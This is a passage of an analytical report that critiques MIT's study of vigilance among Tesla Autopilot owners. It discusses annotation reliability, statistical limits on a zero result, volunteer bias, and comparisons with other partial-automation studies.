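Niedermeyer, otherwise a harsh critic of the study, wrote in The Drive that human labellers could assess the relative risk of road conditions more or less accurately. He aimed most of his criticism at the choice of drivers. He may be right about risk, but deciding whether a road looks dangerous is probably easier than deciding whether a driver reacted to the danger within a second.

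Several people annotated each tricky situation until they agreed, which is better than relying on one person, who might lose concentration. But agreement reached by discussion doesn't show how much the annotators differed beforehand, and neither the abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* nor the press accounts give a figure for that.

Wang and Zhou checked their labels, but for a different question. Team members relabeled 325 clips as turns, lane changes, stops at lights or signs, continued driving or unclear cases, without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones 79.4 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Trained people disagreed on about one clip in five, on a question that looks easier than whether a driver reacted in time.

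High agreement between annotators is less informative when the event is rare. If two annotators each watch 1,000 epochs and each mark ten different ones as late, they agree on 980, or 98 percent. Yet they have not agreed on a single late response, and kappa is slightly below zero. If they then discuss the 20 disputed epochs and decide each time that the response was not late, they end with complete agreement and no late responses. There is no evidence that this happened at MIT, but the published result would look the same if it had.

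The team could have tested its annotators by mixing in clips of known late responses, such as staged ones, and counting how many they caught. If the annotators had caught only half, the sample could easily have contained late responses that they missed.

### The 425 unexplained responses

The "other" category held 4.9 percent of the responses, or about 425. The abstract describes the driver as functionally vigilant in all cases, so the annotators presumably judged these responses acceptable as well. But if the category included responses whose timing the annotators could not determine, they could not have confirmed that the driver was vigilant in all cases.

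Even a few late responses among the 425 would change the result. The last column below compares them with the 390 or so rapid responses, assuming that both kinds follow hazards the driver had not anticipated.

| Late responses among the 425 | Share of all 8,682 | Share of unanticipated hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 (about 1 in 100) | 0.05% | 1% |
| 43 (about 1 in 10) | 0.5% | 10% |
| 106 (about 1 in 4) | 1.2% | 21% |

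If a tenth of the "other" responses were late, the owners would still have coped with 99.5 percent of tricky situations and could still have been called vigilant, but they would have been late for about one in ten of the hazards that surprised them. A definition of "other" would settle most of this. Without one, it's reasonable to treat the zero as the annotators' finding for about 8,260 responses and as probable, but unexplained, for the rest.

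### How much zero can rule out

A reader commenting under Rei's summary objected that nobody should believe a figure of 0 percent without a confidence interval. The limit of one in 2,900 given earlier is the upper end of such an interval, assuming the annotators were right about every response. If drivers respond late in a fraction *p* of tricky situations and the situations are independent, the probability of seeing no late responses in *n* situations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing none at the 95 percent level. For small *p* the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

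With *n* = 8,682, the limit is 0.035 percent, or one late response per 37,500 miles when spread over all 112,427 Autopilot miles. But the annotators covered only about 71 percent of the stretches on Autopilot, or roughly 80,000 miles if those stretches were of typical length, which makes the limit one per 27,000 miles. The 21 cars averaged about 5,400 Autopilot miles each, so finding no late responses is consistent with a rate as high as about one for every five cars in the study.

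The calculation wrongly treats each situation as new information. One participant wrote on Slashdot that the recordings of their trips were recognisable as the drive to work. If that driver took over at the same crest every morning for a year, the annotators would have counted a couple of hundred timely responses but learned little more than they did from the first few. They would have learned even less about an owner with different habits.

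For one percentage that Wang and Zhou calculated from 3,827 takeovers, the interval that allows for repeated events from the same driver is about twice as wide as it would be if every event were independent. This is equivalent to having less than a quarter as many events. In one of their analyses, five of 182 drivers supplied 75 of the 308 disengagements.

The MIT sample had far more events per person. If about 34 owners contributed equally, each supplied around 255 tricky situations. A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of events per driver and *ρ* is the correlation between two events from the same driver. Nobody knows *ρ* here. If it were 0.01, the 8,682 situations would count as about 2,450 independent ones, and the limit would rise to one late response in about 820. At 0.05, they would count as about 630, and the limit would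 be one in 210. The correction is rough when the count is zero, but any positive correlation would raise the limit.

The rule of three also applies to drivers instead of situations. Suppose some owners are careless enough that they would certainly have responded late during the study, and the rest never would. Finding no careless owner among 34 is then compatible with up to 3/34, or about 9 percent, of similar owners being careless. The team itself worried about such a minority, and more epochs from the same people would have told it little more about the minority's size.

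These limits apply only to situations that ended in a disengagement. Extending them to hazards in general requires the ratio *a*/*b*. If a missed hazard is a hundredth as likely as a noticed one to end in a disengagement, the basic limit of one in 2,900 becomes a true miss rate of about 3.3 percent. The MIT result would then be real evidence against the invented example, in which drivers missed 5 percent of hazards, because annotators would have expected to find four or five misses but found none. If the ratio is one in a thousand, the limit rises to 26 percent, which rules out very little.

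The limit on inattention is tighter for hazards that Autopilot could not have handled, because a miss would nearly always have left a trace, but the number of such hazards is unknown. If there were 390, as many as there were rapid responses, and the owners' attention lapsed at random, zero late responses would imply that they were inattentive less than 1 percent of the time. If Autopilot would have failed in only 60 of the 8,682 situations, the owners could have been inattentive up to 5 percent of the time, and with 20 failures the limit would be 15 percent.

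## Were the volunteer owners like other drivers?

The drivers in the study had volunteered, and owners who volunteer may differ from those who don't. The cameras may also have changed how the volunteers drove.

### Flyers, forums and $1,000

MIT's AgeLab, a research programme best known for its work on older people, began enrolling Tesla owners from the Boston area in February 2016. Fridman and colleagues report that the team recruited through flyers, forums, word of mouth, social networks and online referrals. *MIT $1000 study wants to analyze Model S drivers for a year* (2016), a post on a Tesla news blog, describes a poster on a charging point near the campus. The participant who commented on Slashdot under Rei's summary had picked up a flyer at the Tesla service centre in Watertown.

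According to Electrek's *Tesla drivers can earn up to $1,000*, the AgeLab offered $150 for the installation, $50 a month, $50 for each visit to the car and $50 for questionnaires and interviews. It also paid a $200 bonus for bringing in another owner, which gave participants a reason to recruit people they knew. In February 2017 one participant, jmanning, posted *Mass owners of AP2 vehicles please contact me to earn $$..seriously* on the Tesla Motors Club forum, telling Massachusetts owners of newer cars about the money and praising the researchers for "working hard to make autonomous driving a safer reality".

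The pay did not depend on how anyone drove. It was also modest for people who could afford a Model S, so interest in the technology probably motivated them at least as much.

### Who signed up

The best description of the owners comes from early in the study, when it had 17 Teslas. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues reported on the 13 participants who completed a questionnaire in autumn 2016. Twelve were men and one was a woman. They were aged 21 to 75, with an average of 46.5, and all drove a Model S or Model X. Later recruits and partners who shared a car may have changed the balance.

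The team acknowledged that the study had no teenage drivers. It also didn't include the Model 3, the cheaper car that brought Autopilot to many more people from 2017. By design, it included only people who agreed to be recorded.

How much these gaps matter depends on which drivers the result is meant to describe. Few teenagers had their own Model S, so leaving them out matters little when describing Autopilot owners in 2016. The omission would matter a great deal when predicting what happens once partial automation is standard in family cars. The shortage of women may partly reflect who was buying Teslas. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues filmed 16 owners who used Autopilot daily for *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018), and 14 were men.

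### Niedermeyer's objections

Edward Niedermeyer argued in The Drive that the team had recruited Tesla fans. He described the Tesla Motors Club forum as intensely pro-Tesla and noted its active investor section. He also wrote that a high percentage of Tesla owners held shares in the company, especially those likely to answer an appeal on such a forum. The forum recruitment is well documented, but Niedermeyer gave no figure for share ownership, and nobody has shown how many of the MIT participants held Tesla stock.

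This led him to a more serious objection, that such people would "perform" safe driving for a study they expected to vindicate one of Tesla's main selling points. Some evidence that he did not mention supports this. In July 2016 Fridman presented the project, which then had nine cars, at TMC Connect, a gathering of Tesla owners. Electrek reported that he wanted to use more data than Tesla itself was using to back the company's claim that Autopilot was safer than manual driving. Anyone who heard the talk or read about it before signing up could have guessed which result Fridman hoped for.

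It is still conjecture that owners acted on this knowledge. A driver can't fake noticing a car that brakes unexpectedly, and keeping up an act over thousands of miles would be tiring. But a Tesla fan could easily leave the phone in a pocket for a year. The annotators would then be right to record that driver's responses as prompt, but the same person might have driven differently if no one had been watching.

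Niedermeyer also objected that some participants had been screened and trained. They had passed a criminal record check and a review of their driving history, then received more instruction than a Tesla buyer normally gets. Fridman and colleagues do describe these steps, including a highway practice drive of at least 30 minutes with a researcher, but the steps applied to people who borrowed an MIT-owned car for about a month. The Tesla drivers were in the long study, which used participants' own cars. The training covered systems including Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise, but not Autopilot. The six non-Tesla cars in the fleet were two Volvos, two Cadillacs and two Range Rovers.

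So this objection does not apply to the Tesla result. Niedermeyer first tied it to the short-term drivers, but later in the article he contrasted the study's participants with users "who received no special screening or training", which blurs the distinction between the short-term drivers and the Tesla owners. The Tesla owners chose how to prepare themselves. Only six of the 13 whom Seppelt and colleagues surveyed said they had learned about Autopilot from the owner's manual.

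The month-long loans might even have produced a better sample. The AgeLab advertised them beyond Tesla owners and fans, for instance on Boston Moms, a site for local parents, offering a new car, free tolls and a full tank. If MIT had lent Teslas to those readers, it would have had Autopilot drivers with no particular attachment to the company.

### A small sample of a selected group

Missy Cummings objected to the small sample, and the researchers partly agreed. Business Insider reported that they gave the sample's size as one reason for not extending the findings to all Autopilot users.

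A larger sample would not have made the volunteers typical, but the two problems do compound each other. Suppose a careless owner is *r* times as likely to volunteer as a careful one. Then:

odds of carelessness among volunteers = odds among all owners × *r*

If *r* is 1, finding no careless driver among 34 means that up to about 9 percent of all owners could still be careless. That limit rises to about 16 percent if careless owners are half as likely to volunteer, and to about a third if they are a fifth as likely, so 34 drivers are too few to rule out a large share of careless owners if self-selection was quite strong. With 340 volunteers and still no careless driver, the limit would be about 4 percent even when *r* is a fifth.

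Nobody has measured *r*, and it could be above 1. A Slashdot commenter argued that drivers who enrol are comfortable with surveillance, and supposed that this biased the result. But drivers who are comfortable on camera aren't necessarily careful. Della Cava, for example, mentioned owners who filmed themselves while the car drove itself.

### Which way would each effect push?

Critics of the sample tend to conflate self-selection, the effect of being filmed, and the technical knowledge of early adopters. All three could make the owners look more vigilant than other drivers, but two could also make them look less vigilant.

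| Effect | What is documented | What is conjectured | Push on measured vigilance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | The team paid volunteers and recruited partly through Tesla forums | Volunteers were more careful than other owners, or trusted Autopilot more | Up if more careful, down if more trusting |
| Being filmed | Owners knew that three cameras were recording | They put phones away or watched the road more because of it | Up, probably less so over time |
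| Technical knowledge | The team described Tesla owners as tech-savvy | They knew Autopilot's weaknesses better than later buyers would | Up, unless knowledge made them overconfident |

An enthusiast may well be worse at supervising Autopilot than a sceptic. Someone who buys a car partly for Autopilot, and defends it online, has reasons to trust it and so to stop checking on it. Niedermeyer quoted Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. This is weak evidence, since experienced users drive most of the Autopilot miles and would have most of the accidents even if they were no more complacent than beginners. But it does show that Musk did not think familiarity with the system protected drivers.

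The owners surveyed by Seppelt and colleagues had each learned about Autopilot in several ways, 3.7 on average. Yet seven of the 13 said they frequently used it in rain or snow, although the manual warned that these conditions impaired its performance. The researchers could not tell whether these owners were unaware of the warning or ignored it. If they knew about it, they were admitting a bad habit, which is slight evidence that they were not performing for the researchers.

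### How long does a camera matter?

Fridman did not think the cameras were a problem. According to Electrek, he spoke of a "nose pick factor", the time people take to forget that someone is filming them, and gave a rule of thumb that it is generally less than a minute. The Slashdot participant, a single pseudonymous source, gave a similar account, reporting that they remembered the cameras perhaps 1 percent of the time and paid extra attention then.

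If that were typical, the effect would be tiny. An owner who would otherwise be inattentive 5 percent of the time would still be inattentive 4.95 percent of the time, even if thinking of the cameras always made them fully attentive. But people are unlikely to report this accurately. Someone who stops texting in the first week because of the camera may have lost the habit by the tenth and forgotten why. The cars also had window labels warning passengers about the recording, so the reminders never fully stopped.

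The length of the study is a better defence than anyone's recollection. Owners in the long study were to take part for more than a year. If self-consciousness about the cameras lasted a month and each owner contributed evenly over twelve, excluding the first month would leave about 7,960 tricky situations, still with no late response. The upper limit on the rate of late responses would rise only from one in 2,900 to one in 2,650. So if the effect of the cameras wore off within weeks or even a few months, it can't explain why no late responses were found.

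Some drivers in other studies behaved badly even though they were being filmed. Shutko and colleagues recorded their owners for only three days, when self-consciousness should have been near its peak, and some still kept their hands off the wheel most of the time. Felts, in *Researchers Present at 2021 Human Factors and Ergonomics Society Meeting*, summarised a later AgeLab presentation on 16 Tesla owners, a significant portion of whom took their hands off the wheel, stopped attending to the road, or did both as soon as Autopilot was on. But these studies can't show how much worse the same people would have driven without cameras.

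It is hard to measure how much the cameras change drivers' behavior, because drivers get used to the cameras and the automation at the same time. In a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, conducted with the AgeLab, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that some drivers did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* attributes this to their growing comfort with the technology, but growing indifference to the camera would produce the same trend.

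Comparing driving with and without Autopilot could help separate the two. Drivers who have forgotten the camera should become more careless whether or not the automation is on, but growing trust in the automation should make them more careless only when they use it. The MIT team had the recordings for this comparison, since its Tesla owners drove most of their miles without Autopilot. It could also have compared partners who merely shared the car and consented to the filming with the owners who signed up. Those partners had presumably been less eager to join, so a difference between the groups would have given some idea of how much self-selection mattered.

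### Nearly everyone studies volunteers

Fridman asked owners on the Tesla Motors Club forum to fill in a survey so that the team could check whether its results held "across the larger population". But Niedermeyer noted that a forum survey reaches much the same enthusiasts as the study did. Owners also can't report how quickly they react to hazards they failed to notice.

In the study's defense, other researchers also have to rely on volunteers, because they can't ethically put cameras in people's cars without consent. Virginia Tech's *Seeking Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C., area drivers for a research study* (2024) offered $1,100 for six months of recording, close to what MIT had paid for a year. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving and said that active owner communities made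 them easier to recruit.

Lending people a car removes one layer of self-selection, because the participants have not bought the system they are using. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* lent 120 drivers one of ten cars each for four weeks. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 newcomers to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. But loan studies are shorter, so the novelty of the car and camera may not have worn off, and the borrowers are still volunteers.

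Volunteer bias matters even though most studies share it, and it affects some findings more than others. If volunteers on camera are more careful than other drivers, a study that catches them texting probably understates the problem, so its finding of distraction stands. A study that finds them attentive may overstate how attentive other drivers are. The IIHS researchers compared Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist with the same drivers unassisted, and found that they were much more likely to check their phones or eat with the system on. If volunteers generally behave well, that would lower both figures but could not easily create the difference between them. The MIT team reported no such comparison for the tricky situations, so its figure of zero depends much more on the owners being typical.

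## Do drivers switch the automation off when the road gets harder?

The MIT annotators could not judge whether owners chose well when to switch Autopilot on, which is part of self-regulation, one half of functional vigilance. The strongest later support for this half comes from *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023), in which Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues at the University of Utah found that 30 commuters used partial automation less when driving conditions were poor. They described their results as consistent with functional vigilance. Unlike the MIT study, theirs included a planned comparison with the same people driving without automation.

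### One day a week without automation

The 30 drivers, 12 women and 18 men aged 18 to 55, had never used partial automation before. Each spent at least 40 minutes a day commuting on an interstate highway. The team lent each of them a car for six to eight weeks. Fourteen drove a Tesla (eight a Model S and six a Model 3), nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. The choice of car depended on what was available when the driver enrolled, so unlike the MIT owners, these drivers hadn't picked the system they were using. The team had too few drivers in each model to compare the cars, so the results describe partial automation in general, not Autopilot in particular.

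Drivers could use the automation whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when the researchers told them to leave it off. The researchers gave notice the day before and picked another day if the weather was unlike the rest of the week. They then coded the video from this control day and from one ordinary day in the same week with similar weather. This let them compare automated driving, manual driving by choice on ordinary days, and manual driving by instruction on control days.

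The coders first watched each video with strips of painter's tape on the monitor hiding the car's automation icons, and marked everything else, such as texting, yawning and roadworks. They then removed the tape and recorded when the automation was on. The tape mattered because a coder who expects automation to make drivers careless may be quicker to see carelessness when it is on. The team aimed to have 40 percent of the videos coded more than once, and required agreement between coders of at least 0.6 (Cohen's kappa) on the raw codes.

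The team coded 297 hours of video, 136 from control days and 161 from ordinary days. On ordinary days, drivers used the automation for 124 hours and chose to drive manually for the other 37. The team dropped 26 of the 317 control-day videos because the driver had used the automation anyway, apparently through a misunderstanding.

### A real but modest drop in use

The coders counted five kinds of poor conditions: bad weather, traffic slower than 50 mph, roadworks, emergency vehicles and anything else that made driving harder. The team called demand low when none of these was present, moderate when one was, and high when two or more were. On average, drivers used the automation 73 percent of the time at low demand, 71 percent at moderate demand and 61 percent at high demand, according to the project's full technical report, *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and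 Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023).

The test gave F(2, 1072) = 9.93. The F statistic compares the variation between the three levels of demand with the variation within them. If demand made no difference, F should be around 1, and a value this high would arise less than one time in a thousand.

Drivers almost certainly used the automation less in the worst conditions, but the change was fairly small. A single poor condition reduced use by only about three percentage points, and with two or more, drivers still left the automation on three-fifths of the time. This may not be misuse, because the most common poor condition was slow traffic, which these systems can often handle, and the averages don't separate a traffic jam from an icy road. Individual drivers also varied, using the automation for between 25 and 99 percent of their ordinary commutes. A driver who has it on 99 percent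 of the time can't be switching it off for many difficult stretches.

Some of the drop may come from the coding rules rather than the drivers' judgement. The rules counted a driver who slowed below 50 mph in an exit lane with other cars in it as being in traffic, and they appear to have treated the automation as off from the exit sign onwards. A commuter who left the highway at the usual exit could therefore add a little manual driving in "poor conditions" every day.

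The drivers didn't claim to be very selective. Twenty of them completed four surveys during the study, rating statements from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Their average answer to "I do not use the automated systems in heavy traffic" stayed between 3.2 and 3.35, close to neutral. For hilly or curvy roads, the average was 2.7 in the last survey, which leans slightly toward using the automation there.

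Neither overall use of the automation nor the time drivers took to switch it back on changed detectably over the weeks. Cooper and colleagues did not report whether drivers became more selective about when to use it as they gained practice, which would have shown whether people learn to self-regulate by using the system or already do so when they start.

### Which manual driving is the right comparison?

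If drivers prefer automation on easy roads, a simple comparison of automated and manual driving will mislead. Suppose a commuter texts for 6 percent of the time on easy stretches and 2 percent on hard ones, whether or not the automation is on. Easy stretches make up 70 percent of the commute, and the commuter uses automation for 90 percent of the easy driving and 40 percent of the hard driving. Texting then takes up 5.4 percent of the automated time and 3.1 percent of the manual time. Automation seems to increase texting by about 70 percent, but the commuter would text for 4.8 percent of the whole commute with or without it.

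The Utah results look a lot like this. The table shows the share of driving time spent on each behaviour. The figures for the whole ordinary day are approximate because they are this report's own averages of the two preceding columns, weighted by their hours (124 and 37).

| Behaviour | Automated | Manual by choice | Whole ordinary day | Control day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All secondary tasks, added together | 137% | 118% | 133% | 132% |
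| Listening to the radio | 80.3% | 69.9% | 77.9% | 73.9% |
| Tasks needing eyes and hands | 11.9% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Texting | 4.7% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Signs of fatigue | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Fidgeting | 6.9% | 4.6% | 6.3% | 8.8% |

The first row exceeds 100 percent because a driver could do several things at once, usually listening to the radio and something else. Drivers texted more, did more secondary tasks overall and showed more fatigue while using automation than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with control days, the only secondary task that clearly increased was listening to the radio, which the researchers did not consider a significant danger.

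Drivers did far fewer secondary tasks when they had chosen to drive manually than when the researchers had told them to. The automation was off in both cases, so it can't have been distracting them at the time. The most likely explanation, and the one Cooper and colleagues favour, is that drivers chose to drive manually on the harder parts of the commute and left their phones alone there.

Even the control day isn't a perfect match for the automated stretches, because it includes the hard parts of the commute where drivers with automation would have taken over. The fairest comparison is between whole days, since the days were assigned at random. Total secondary activity was almost the same on days with and without access to automation. Drivers seem mostly to have moved their secondary tasks into the automated stretches rather than added new ones.

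A less reassuring possibility is that drivers who want to answer a message switch the automation on first. That would also concentrate texting in the automated stretches and leave the daily total unchanged, but it would mean drivers were using automation as a chance to look away. The team could have separated the two explanations by comparing texting with and without automation in equally demanding driving conditions, but it did not report this comparison.

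The study was also too small to show that automation has no effect on texting. Drivers texted for 0.9 percentage points more of the time with automation than on control days, and the reported test statistic implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 points less to 2.3 points more. At the upper end, they would text about 60 percent more than on control days. Fidgeting doesn't fit the road-difficulty explanation either, because it was highest on control days instead of falling between the other two conditions. Perhaps having to drive without the automation frustrated drivers.

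The control days also help separate the effect of getting used to the cameras from the effect of getting used to the automation. The Utah drivers texted 0.4 percent of the time in the first week, 4.4 percent in the second, and roughly 3 to 5 percent after that. The researchers found no sign that this change depended on whether the automation was on. The increase therefore looks more like drivers relaxing in a borrowed car with a camera than like growing trust in the automation.

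### Where other drivers used it

A Dutch study also found that the result depended on which manual driving was used for comparison. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, had drivers spend a month without automation, then two months using it as they wished. The team could analyse the automation data of only ten people, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs. It could not reliably tell where drivers were looking, so it measured how widely they turned their heads on motorways. With steering and speed automated, drivers turned their heads about as much as in the manual month, but less than when they chose to drive manually in the later months. This was probably because they tended to take the wheel for things like lane changes. A researcher with only the later data could have concluded that automation made drivers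 look around less.

These drivers were quite selective about where they used automation. On motorways they used Level 2 automation 63 percent of the time in the Teslas and 57 percent in the BMWs, but on roads with speed limits below 70 km/h they used any automation less than 8 percent of the time. They also usually drove manually on the links between motorways. This is good evidence that they broadly respected the systems' operational design domain, but ten people can't represent drivers in general, and the eight whose details the team had included no women.

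Measured over total driving time, automation use peaked both in stop-and-go traffic below 30 km/h and at high speeds. But when Stapel and colleagues averaged over trips, drivers used it least between 10 and 60 km/h. Both results can be true if drivers leave the automation on in long jams but take over when they slow down only briefly, for example to leave the motorway. Congestion, the main component of "high demand" in Utah, can therefore be a reason to use automation as well as to avoid it.

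Drivers also used automation more as a journey went on. The share of motorway driving they did manually fell from 40 percent in the first half hour to 27.5 percent in the second. The researchers suggested that this may be related to fatigue, though longer trips may also contain more uninterrupted motorway. If fatigue is the reason, drivers are handing over the easier task of driving and keeping the task of monitoring the automation, which tired people are likely to do badly.

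In *Driver Behavior and the Use of Automation in Real-World Driving* (2021), Pnina Gershon and colleagues at MIT studied how people used Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving on mapped highways. They counted an average of 9.98 transfers of control per drive (Dalgaard, *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*, 2021). Gershon had expected drivers to switch the system on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway, and she was surprised to find so much collaboration between driver and car.

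Frequent transfers of control support part of the MIT claim, because a driver who keeps switching is not a passive passenger and each spell of manual driving is a break from monitoring. But Dalgaard also reports that the drivers intervened because they preferred to drive, not because they were responding to danger. Their interventions therefore show that they were active, but not that they adjusted to the difficulty of the road. In the Tesla study, by contrast, annotators found that 46 percent of disengagements occurred near a tricky situation. Autopilot drivers may have had more reason to take over because they could use the system on a wider range of roads, but the annotators may also have applied a broad definition of "tricky".

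Cadillac restricts Super Cruise to mapped highways, whereas Tesla let owners choose which roads to use Autopilot on. In the MIT-AVT data that Yang and colleagues analysed, 99.3 percent of Super Cruise takeovers and 92 percent of Autopilot takeovers happened on freeways or other highways. The eight Tesla drivers therefore kept mostly to major roads without being forced to. However, the category included secondary highways, which can have ordinary junctions, and takeovers show only where drivers stopped using Autopilot, not how long they used it on each type of road.

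In the same set of takeovers, some drivers acted before the traffic got harder and others waited until it had. In 119 of the 525 Autopilot cases, drivers took over at around 50 mph and then slowed considerably. Half of them were about to leave the highway. The others soon dropped to about 22 mph on average, so they had probably seen slow traffic ahead and taken control before reaching it. But in another 81 cases, Autopilot was still on at average speeds of 14 to 26 mph, close behind another vehicle. Autopilot had tended to steer more than usual just before these takeovers, and Yang and colleagues inferred that the drivers thought they could do better. These drivers were supervising the car, but they left Autopilot on as the traffic got harder and took over once they disliked what it was doing.

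### Does choosing an easy road amount to vigilance?

Cooper and colleagues wrote that their results fit the hypothesis that drivers keep enough functional vigilance to "naturally slip in and out of automation" as demands change. That is a reasonable description of self-regulation on an interstate, but several features of the study limit how widely it applies.

Unlike the MIT owners, who mostly taught themselves, the Utah drivers took a defensive driving course, watched a half-hour video about their car, spent half an hour going over its controls with a researcher and practised on the highway. The researchers also encouraged them to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, which probably led them to use it more than they otherwise would have. The team coded only interstate commutes, where drivers knew the route and the systems were meant to work, so the study can't show whether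 drivers would have kept the automation off on a city street.

The coders marked what drivers did with their hands, voices and devices, and gaze was not one of the main measures. Their rules excluded slight checks of a phone or smartwatch, so a driver could glance at either many times without adding to the total for secondary tasks.

The attention reminders are harder to reconcile with the favourable reading. Among drivers who received any, reminders became more frequent over the study, F(1, 423) = 9.84, p = 0.002. The rise was not steady. The average was 0.21 per minute in the first week, reached about 0.36 in the fifth and sixth, and fell back to 0.20 in the seventh, by which time only 17 of the 30 drivers still had data. Some drivers got one reminder every half hour and others nearly two a minute, which they treated as a nuisance and silenced with light pressure on the wheel. (The coders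 usually counted a Tesla reminder twice, once for the text and once for the flashing light, so the exact rates mean little.)

In all the cars except the Cadillac, these reminders responded to the driver's hands, so a rise in their number doesn't necessarily mean that drivers had stopped watching the road. Strayer and colleagues wrote in the technical report that drivers "paid less attention to the driving task", but in the journal article they wrote more cautiously that drivers "modified their attention". In the article they also interpret the rise as drivers testing the system's limits, in line with the phases of adaptation proposed by Dunn and colleagues. That may be right, but complacency would produce the same rise. If fewer reminders would have been taken as good supervision and more are taken as healthy exploration, it is hard to see what number of reminders could have been evidence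 against functional vigilance.

Other parts of the project also give reasons for doubt. At the end, 16 of 29 drivers agreed that they would rely heavily on automation if they were tired or distracted, and nine disagreed. That is a form of self-regulation, but it puts the least alert drivers in charge of monitoring. (About 70 percent did say that they would be uncomfortable using the automation without watching it closely.)

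The researchers also tested the drivers on two highways before and after the weeks of commuting. The drivers pressed a button each time a device on their arm vibrated, which it did every three to five seconds. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. At first, the drivers seemed to pay more attention to driving with the automation on than with it off. After six to eight weeks, their attention to driving with it on had fallen on the simpler highway. Measurements of brain activity showed no such decline, so the evidence is mixed. But if the button-press results are accurate, attention fell on the kind of road where drivers are most inclined to use automation.

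Drivers who choose easy roads meet fewer hazards, but that doesn't show they will notice the ones that remain. A driver who meets four hazards per thousand miles and misses 5 percent of them misses 0.2 per thousand miles. If the driver then uses automation only on roads with half as many hazards, but misses 10 percent, the result is still 0.2. The Utah study provides evidence about how many hazards drivers meet and almost none about how likely they are to miss them, because the team neither staged hazards nor measured how quickly drivers noticed real ones.

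Some hazards also arise without warning. A lorry that pulls across a clear, dry highway would do so in what the Utah coders called low demand, when drivers had the automation on almost three-quarters of the time. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) drew on a year of recordings from 50 people driving their own cars, and 47 of the 235 safety-critical events in them involved the use of automation. Whether a fifth is high or low depends on how much of their driving the owners did with the automation on, and on which roads.

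## Did Autopilot's mistakes keep its drivers alert?

The MIT team thought the Tesla owners it studied might have stayed alert because Autopilot made so many mistakes, and because they had learned where it failed by trying it on all kinds of roads. If so, their vigilance depended on flaws that Tesla was working to remove. Niedermeyer concluded in The Drive that functional vigilance should decline as updates improved the software and drivers got used to it.

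The MIT team could not use its own result to test whether Autopilot's mistakes kept drivers alert. Showing this requires some drivers to be less alert than others, and the annotators found no late responses from anyone. Even a comparison of cars with older and newer Autopilot hardware would have found zero late responses in both groups.

### Showing flaws and having them

The idea had appeared in earlier work by the team's leader. Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, proposed seven principles for cars that share the driving with a person, including one called "Imperfect by Design". He wanted designers to focus on communicating a car's limitations instead of removing them. His prototype displayed the road as its software perceived it, including how uncertain the software was, and told the driver aloud when the risk changed. He reported that simply showing drivers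 this picture worked better than warning them.

That is quite different from learning about Autopilot through its errors. A driver who can see that the car has low confidence in its detection of a faded lane marking has more time to prepare than one who finds out when the car starts to drift. The second driver also learns nothing if the marking happens to be clear that day.

Fridman also thought that a car that shared control with its driver needed only "good" perception of the road but "exceptional" sensing of the driver. He noted that Tesla's Model 3 had a cabin camera but that, to his knowledge, the company was not using it to assess the driver. By his own standard, Autopilot lacked the driver monitoring that its flaws called for.

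### When better software makes for worse supervision

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman explains the critics' prediction with a hypothetical car that stops at stop signs. If it stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one, but he doubts that anyone will be ready when it has stopped at 999 in a row and fails to stop at the thousandth.

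The driver's trust would be understandable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. By the rule of three, 999 successes and no failures are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one sign in 333. At that rate, someone who passes ten stop signs a day could expect a failure roughly once a month.

Driving can become safer even if the driver supervises less well. If the car fails at a fraction *f* of stop signs and the driver doesn't catch a fraction *m* of those failures, the car runs a fraction *f* × *m* of all stop signs. Better software makes driving less safe only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *f* falls. The table uses made-up numbers for 100,000 stop signs.

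| Car fails to stop | Driver fails to catch it | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Every time | 1 |

In this example, the most dangerous car is a fairly good one whose driver has stopped checking it, though it still makes too many mistakes to go unchecked. The almost perfect car is the safest, even if its driver never looks. So Niedermeyer and Musk could both be right, with vigilance falling, as Niedermeyer predicts, and eventually ceasing to matter, as Musk does. They disagree partly about how long cars will stay at the middle levels of reliability in the table.

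Another of Koopman's points is a bigger problem for the imperfection hypothesis. He expects drivers to learn which abilities are reliable. If a car handles traffic lights well and stop signs badly, its driver will watch for stop signs and become complacent about lights. An owner whose Autopilot struggles at the crest of a hill may therefore be very alert at hills but no better prepared for a lorry crossing the road. The hypothesis would explain prompt responses to familiar problems, which probably made up much of the MIT sample, but it gives little reason to expect the same response to a rare failure.

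### What frequent failures do in a simulator

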